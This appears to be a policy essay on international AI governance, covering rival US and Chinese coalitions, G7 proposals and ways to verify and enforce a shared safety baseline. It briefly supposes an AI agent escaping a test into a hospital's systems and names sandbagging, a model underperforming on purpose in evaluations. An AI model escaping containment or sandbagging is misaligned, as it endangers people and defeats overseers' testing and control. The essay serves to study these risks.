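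Kazakhstan has practical reasons to want good relations with both powers. *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that the country is planning a data centre complex of up to one gigawatt and wants foreign investment. American partners could supply the most advanced chips. WAICO gives Kazakhstan a say in the rules, and the Kazakh government has offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office. Madiyev said countries now compete for "the opportunity to help shape international AI rules" as well as for technology.

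President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan has praised both sides' initiatives. In July he said WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI. On 1 October he suggested that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence could become a global model after careful discussion, according to the Kazakh news outlet Caravan. The accord is voluntary and the Call for Control proposes mandatory testing, so his support for both leaves it unclear how strict a rule Kazakhstan would accept.

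Other countries are hedging too. Qatar belongs to Pax Silica and helped found WAICO. Indonesia signed the WAICO agreement, and Bean reports that American officials want to include the country in a later phase of Pax Pass even though it hasn't joined Pax Silica.

Hedging is easy as long as neither side demands exclusivity. It would become harder if Washington refused to sell advanced chips to countries that might pass them on to China. Governments like Kazakhstan's could do more for safety by asking both suppliers for the same test results. They would need to ask together, because one medium-sized buyer has little bargaining power.

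### The companies' proposal at the G7

At the G7 lunch in Évian on 17 June, company leaders proposed a coalition centred on safety standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for the United States to lead it and shape international AI rules, according to CNBC's sources. The Next Web reports that Amodei suggested cooperation on structured access to frontier models (access under agreed conditions), on trade in chips and components that excludes China, and on countering AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

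Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum that would set accepted testing standards and impartially analyze models' capabilities and risks. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

The idea is promising because it could link access to American models to safety standards. A country that wanted the best models would have a reason to adopt the coalition's tests, and developers would face one set of tests instead of many. The US government had just taken Amodei's models offline, so he had a clear interest in more predictable rules.

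In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that governments should accept the AI standards offer with two changes: governments and civil society should help write the standards, and the standards should be enforceable. Without these changes, he argues, companies would get uniform technical rules and governments would only appear to act.

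One of Wheeler's examples is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It can blacklist countries that don't meet its standards, which makes banks wary of dealing with them. The other is the bank capital rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis and enforced by national regulators. Most of the AI rules Wheeler wants concern competition, such as fair access to computing power, but the same methods could enforce safety tests.

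The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is an encouraging example because it started small and grew. China joined in 2007, and more than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to the group's standards. It works partly because almost every country needs access to international banking.

A US-led AI coalition would have more trouble getting the United States to follow its standards than getting its partners to. It could threaten to cut off a partner's access to American models, but this wouldn't work on the United States, which already has them. The coalition would therefore need American law, or at least firm contracts with American developers, to apply its standards in the country that produces most frontier models. If China stayed outside, American officials could still argue that a strict standard would help Chinese companies catch up.

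### What Trump and Xi agreed

Direct talks between the two leaders could address that problem but have produced little so far. Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026. In mid-July, according to The Next Web, their governments were still preparing for their first official AI talks under Trump.

The September summit in Washington produced somewhat more. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the two governments set up a dialogue channel on AI's risks and benefits and planned a follow-up exchange for November. According to the White House, they also agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

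The most practical use for such a channel is probably to notify the other country of incidents, which would suit the narrow deal on AI incidents that the two countries reached around the same time. Suppose an American company's agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese officials might take this for a deliberate attack. A quick message explaining what had happened and how to stop the agent could limit the damage and prevent retaliation.

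Notifying each other of an AI escape wouldn't slow either country's AI development, and each would have a reason to do it, because it wouldn't want the other to mistake an accident for an attack. But a government can report only what it knows, and a company may hide an incident from its own regulators. Notification could be the first part of a shared baseline, but it does nothing to prevent an escape, so the baseline would also need rules on testing or containment.

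Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Trump said that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." A leader who believes this will probably be much more willing to accept a hotline than a rule that could delay an American model.

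### Whether rival clubs prevent a common baseline

Rival coalitions are a concern because each side is competing for partners, and a safety rule makes its offer less attractive unless the other side has the same rule. American officials promote light regulation, and Chinese officials promise few constraints. Several participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion also feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would encourage governments to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. A government might then reject a sensible test because the other bloc had proposed it.

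But membership in these clubs has not stopped governments from supporting safety rules. At least eight countries in Pax Silica signed the Call for Control: Australia, Finland, Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. At least three of WAICO's founders also signed it: Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa. Neither club's founding text forbids mandatory testing.

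The two coalitions could therefore adopt the same minimum safety standard separately. The US government could require any model in a subsidised export package to pass tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. WAICO's council could recommend the same tests to its members. If those members made the tests mandatory, Chinese developers would have to pass them to sell in those countries. Neither government would have to join the other's organisation or sign a joint treaty.

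This would work best for tests that both sides already consider useful. Both action plans support testing and evaluation, and neither government wants terrorists to get help with a biological weapon. It would work much less well for a limit on how fast developers may advance AI, because each government would suspect the other of ignoring it. In most of the race models, a rule that only one side obeys can leave that side behind without making the world much safer.

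Separate adoption also leaves companies' internal use of models uncovered, because export conditions apply to models sold abroad. Several of the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 happened while developers were testing models internally. A baseline that covered internal use would need domestic rules in both the United States and China, and partner countries cannot impose those rules.

The main obstacle to a common safety baseline is that the United States and China don't yet want binding safety duties for their own developers. The rivalry between their coalitions is a lesser obstacle. If both governments came to accept such duties, the coalitions could spread a minimum standard faster than the UN could, because their leaders control technology that other countries want.

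## Verification and enforcement of a shared minimum

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that governments may refuse to bind their own AI companies unless they can see that rivals are doing the same. A shared minimum standard makes a race less dangerous only if nobody can secretly break it. Governments can already check compliance with some simple rules, such as a requirement that models on public sale pass outside tests. They can't yet do this for detailed rules about what happens inside data centres, and no existing institution could easily punish the United States or China for a breach.

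### When cheating pays

The calculation for companies' voluntary promises also works for states. A state has a reason to comply as long as

p × L ≥ G,

where p is the chance of detection, L is the penalty and G is the gain from cheating. If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 40, the chance of detection must be at least 25%. If the gain is 30, it must be 75%. Above 40, even certain detection isn't enough.

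A government that expects AI to bring a permanent military or economic lead may see the gain from violating the shared minimum as practically unlimited. It may also expect to escape the penalty, since other countries could do little to a state that already had that lead. Violations therefore have to be detected early, while rivals can still respond.

The gain from cheating depends on the rule. A state that secretly lets its companies skip six weeks of testing gains about six weeks, which would rarely decide a race. It also bears part of the risk of an accident. A state that ignores a limit on the speed of development could gain much more, so that kind of rule needs far better verification.

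Combining several weak checks can make a violation much more likely to be detected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods: security features in chips, devices that record data traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If three of these each had a 10% chance of catching a violation, there would be a 27% chance that at least one would succeed, which is enough for the first example above. With all six, the chance would be 47%. The real figure would be lower if the methods failed together, as when a government intimidates both whistleblowers and the staff whom inspectors interview.

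### Records of computing power

Records of who owns AI chips can show where someone could be building a frontier model, but not whether the developer tested it.

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*).

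Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it located only 15% of the chips in its survey of large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think a thorough search might still leave about a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. The table gives facility sizes in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The last column is a rough estimate of how long each facility would need to perform 10²⁵ calculations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second.

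| Chips | Power | What a satellite might see | Can it identify the facility? | Time to 10²⁵ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | Yes, and hiding it is difficult | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or chillers too big for the building | Usually | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hotels and supermarkets | Rarely | 10 months |
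| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No | 8 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below it. They could not rule out that a state could deliberately hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Satellites therefore work well for checking the largest projects but poorly for detecting a secret project of moderate size.

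Ownership records expose fewer secrets than the other methods, though rivals could use a complete register to learn how much computing power a country has and where to attack it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now. A chip register is possible in the near term, and so are location checks that measure how quickly a chip answers signals from known servers. Tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread.

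One obstacle to a register is that no central body exists to demand hardware inventories. For this reason, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), which assessed 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use, rated compulsory inventories as hard to introduce. A public database of news, patents, shipping records and company announcements would be much easier, since researchers could build it without any government's consent.

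### Inspecting data centres

On-site inspectors can count chips, compare the count with a country's declaration and check that idle machines are off. Ansari considers these inspections feasible today, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also can't tell from looking at a chip what it computed in the past.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a way to check how a group of AI chips was used in the past. Devices on every data cable between the chips and the outside world would compute hashes of the data passing through, which are short digital fingerprints that don't reveal the data. An auditor could later ask for a piece of the original data and check whether it matched its fingerprint, in a separate facility that protects the developer's secrets. Cankaya and colleagues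 describe the result as raw evidence of how someone used the chips, so auditors would still have to work out whether that use broke a rule.

Data centres hold some of the most sensitive information in AI, including model weights, training methods and possibly military work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres separately from other computing and away from military sites, so that inspectors see less information unrelated to the agreement.

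Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't yet reliably verify rules about the calculations run in data centres, but probably could if governments made a serious effort for five years. This estimate is fairly cautious about technology, because it assumes that algorithms will improve rapidly and that training will be spread across many small sites. One of their verification schemes needs special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked and trust.

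### Independent evaluation of models

Outside testing is the most practical form of verification available now. Testers can check a model directly for the problems a safety baseline covers, such as help with biological weapons or safeguards that are easy to defeat. If the model is on public sale, a rival government's testing institute can buy access and run its own tests without asking permission.

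To test an unreleased model, inspectors need the developer's cooperation, and they must also know that the model they receive is the one the company actually uses and that the company has no other, more dangerous model elsewhere. Baker and colleagues treat this as much of the verification problem, because inspectors have to identify the models, data and code in use before they can run the tests an agreement requires. Secure hardware in some chips can already be used to verify what software ran on them, but Ansari notes that this doesn't yet work across the hundreds or thousands of chips used to train a frontier model.

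Testing can expose a model's abilities, its weaknesses and sometimes dangerous knowledge, which is another reason to report only whether the model passed. The test questions also need to be kept secret, because a developer that knew them could prepare its model for them. Harack and colleagues also list "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse than it can, as an open problem.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

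Employees can reveal what satellites and meters miss, such as a skipped test or a secret data centre. A large project is hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that it involves hardware suppliers and the technicians who install the cooling, as well as researchers. The paper also suggests sting operations, in which officials pose as buyers or sellers of illegal chips.

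Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them ready to use. They could protect trade secrets by accepting only confidential reports on a narrow list of violations. Their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The Paris signatories promised confidential channels, but reporting a company to one's own government is much less risky than reporting that government to a foreign inspector. Few people may come forward in a country that treats reporting to a foreign inspector as treason.

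### Institutions that could enforce a baseline

Detecting violations matters only if it leads to consequences. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international AI organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. The table compares this proposal with three existing systems.

| System | What it checks | Enforcement step | Where the comparison with AI fails |
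|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries (proposed) | Whether a country's AI regulation meets shared standards | Members ban imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and may refuse to export chips to them | Customs officers can't see which AI helped to make a product |
| Aviation safety audits | Whether a country supervises its airlines properly | Other countries ban its airlines | A plane has to land at an airport, but people can use a model over the internet |
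| Nuclear safeguards | Whether nuclear material matches a country's declarations | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) refers violations to the UN Security Council | The United States and China have vetoes there, and model files are easier to copy than uranium |
| Financial-crime peer review | Whether laws against money laundering exist and work | The Financial Action Task Force puts a country on a grey or black list | Most money passes through banks, but a developer can use its own chips |

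One proposal is for a new international organisation to certify countries, which would protect secrets better than having it inspect companies. American regulators would examine American developers, Chinese regulators would examine Chinese ones, and the organisation would audit the regulators. It could also monitor companies on behalf of countries that lack specialists. But rivals would have to trust each other's regulators, at least until better technical checks exist. The proposal also leaves out military AI.

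Trager and colleagues would make adopting the trade bans a condition of certification. Members usually have to find the political will to punish a violator, and each hopes that others will do it. Under this rule, the punishment would already be in national law, so a government would have to act to avoid it. But if a country with a large market left the scheme, others might follow.

Aviation is the most encouraging precedent, because the United States and China both enforce its minimum standards through their own laws. American regulators can ban a country's airlines if its oversight falls short, and Chinese law recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet the international minimum. However, neither government gains a strategic advantage from unsafe airlines, while either might gain one from less cautious AI development.

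Nuclear safeguards had powerful supporters because the states with nuclear weapons all wanted to stop other countries from getting them. An AI baseline, however, has to restrain the leading powers. The institution proposed in the Call for Control would face this problem too, and the Call mentions verification but doesn't name any penalty.

### Barrett's self-enforcing treaties

There is no world government to make a state join a treaty or stay in it. The economist Scott Barrett, who studied environmental agreements, therefore asked which treaties countries would keep because doing so served their own interests.

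Suppose there are ten countries, and each one that enforces a safety rule loses 5 but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. If all ten enforce it, each gains 20 − 5 = 15. But a country that enforces it alone has a net loss of 3, and the enforcing countries gain only if there are at least three of them.

In this example, a treaty among three countries is stable because if one left, the other two would lose by continuing and would stop too. A treaty among four is unstable because a member that left would get 6 from the other three's efforts, instead of the 3 it gets by staying. Barrett found that self-enforcing treaties often attract few members when wide cooperation would do the most good.

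A minimum participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only after enough countries have joined, keeps the first members from bearing the costs alone. The clause may not be credible by itself, because if it required all ten countries and only nine had joined, those nine would still do better by going ahead without the tenth.

Trade measures can make the clause work. Suppose staying out saves a country 3, but each member withholds trade worth 0.5 from every outsider. Once there are seven other members, a country that stays out loses 3.5 in trade, so it does better to join. If the treaty takes effect with eight members, each has a reason to stay and the remaining two have a reason to join.

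The Montreal Protocol on ozone used both methods. It restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, and to take effect it needed ratification by at least 11 parties that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

An AI treaty should probably count computing power in a similar way. The United States has about 75% of it and China about 15%, so a threshold above 85% would require both countries to join. Neither would then have to restrain its companies while the other stayed out, but either could prevent the treaty from taking effect.

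Other countries have some leverage to press the two powers to join, because Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies are among those that dominate chip production. These three governments are unlikely to use it against Washington because they rely on American military support. Trade measures would work much better against a small country that hosted an unsafe developer.

### Objections and replies

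Strict rules could protect the companies that are already ahead. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that industry might capture an international regulator, and Ansari adds that control over computing power could suppress academic and open-source research. Governments can avoid much of this by exempting small projects. Baker and colleagues, for example, consider only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Such an exemption is less helpful to a challenger that is about to exceed the size limit, and the leading companies will still have the most expertise to offer when regulators write the tests.

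The objection about sovereignty is most serious for chips that someone can switch off remotely, because a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, could disable other countries' AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. A simpler reply is that a testing baseline doesn't need off-switches. Countries would still have to let outsiders audit their regulators, but they already accept such audits in aviation.

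Rules based on computing power become outdated quickly. Ansari reports that the amount used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, while better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computing power. A developer could also train a model above a threshold, keep it private, and use it to train a smaller model that falls below the threshold. Governments can respond by testing what models can do and letting a technical body revise the thresholds. But a lower threshold also covers smaller data centres, which satellites can't find.

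Time is also short for the hardware methods, which work only while a few companies dominate chip production. Ansari estimates that this leverage could erode by about 2032 under pessimistic assumptions and 2036 under optimistic ones. He estimates that chip meters would become widespread between 2031 and 2034 if work on them began in 2026.

The most damaging objection to a shared minimum is that the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, may not participate. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, found that the two governments disagree about the UN's role and about the values that rules should reflect. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a Chinese-led report from the World Internet Conference, calls for a framework centred on the UN and criticises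 export controls. American officials reject a UN-centred framework and rely on export controls.

A smaller group could start without them. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could set up the system and use trade to attract others. The EU and its partners could require tests for every model sold in their markets, though this would again leave out models that companies use only internally.

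The two powers might also change their minds after a shock. Baker and colleagues cite the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a severe threat can lead rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. The incidents of 2026 have so far produced only narrow steps, such as the two powers' limited deal on AI incidents. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi also agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons, which is an easy promise to keep because neither side wants to break it.

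Better verification could make cooperation more attractive even without a crisis. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of checking missiles late in the Cold War helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Better verification could also help American companies sell more advanced chips, because if American officials could verify how foreign customers use the chips, they could replace some blanket export bans with narrower limits. Either government could fund verification research now without accepting any limit on its own developers.
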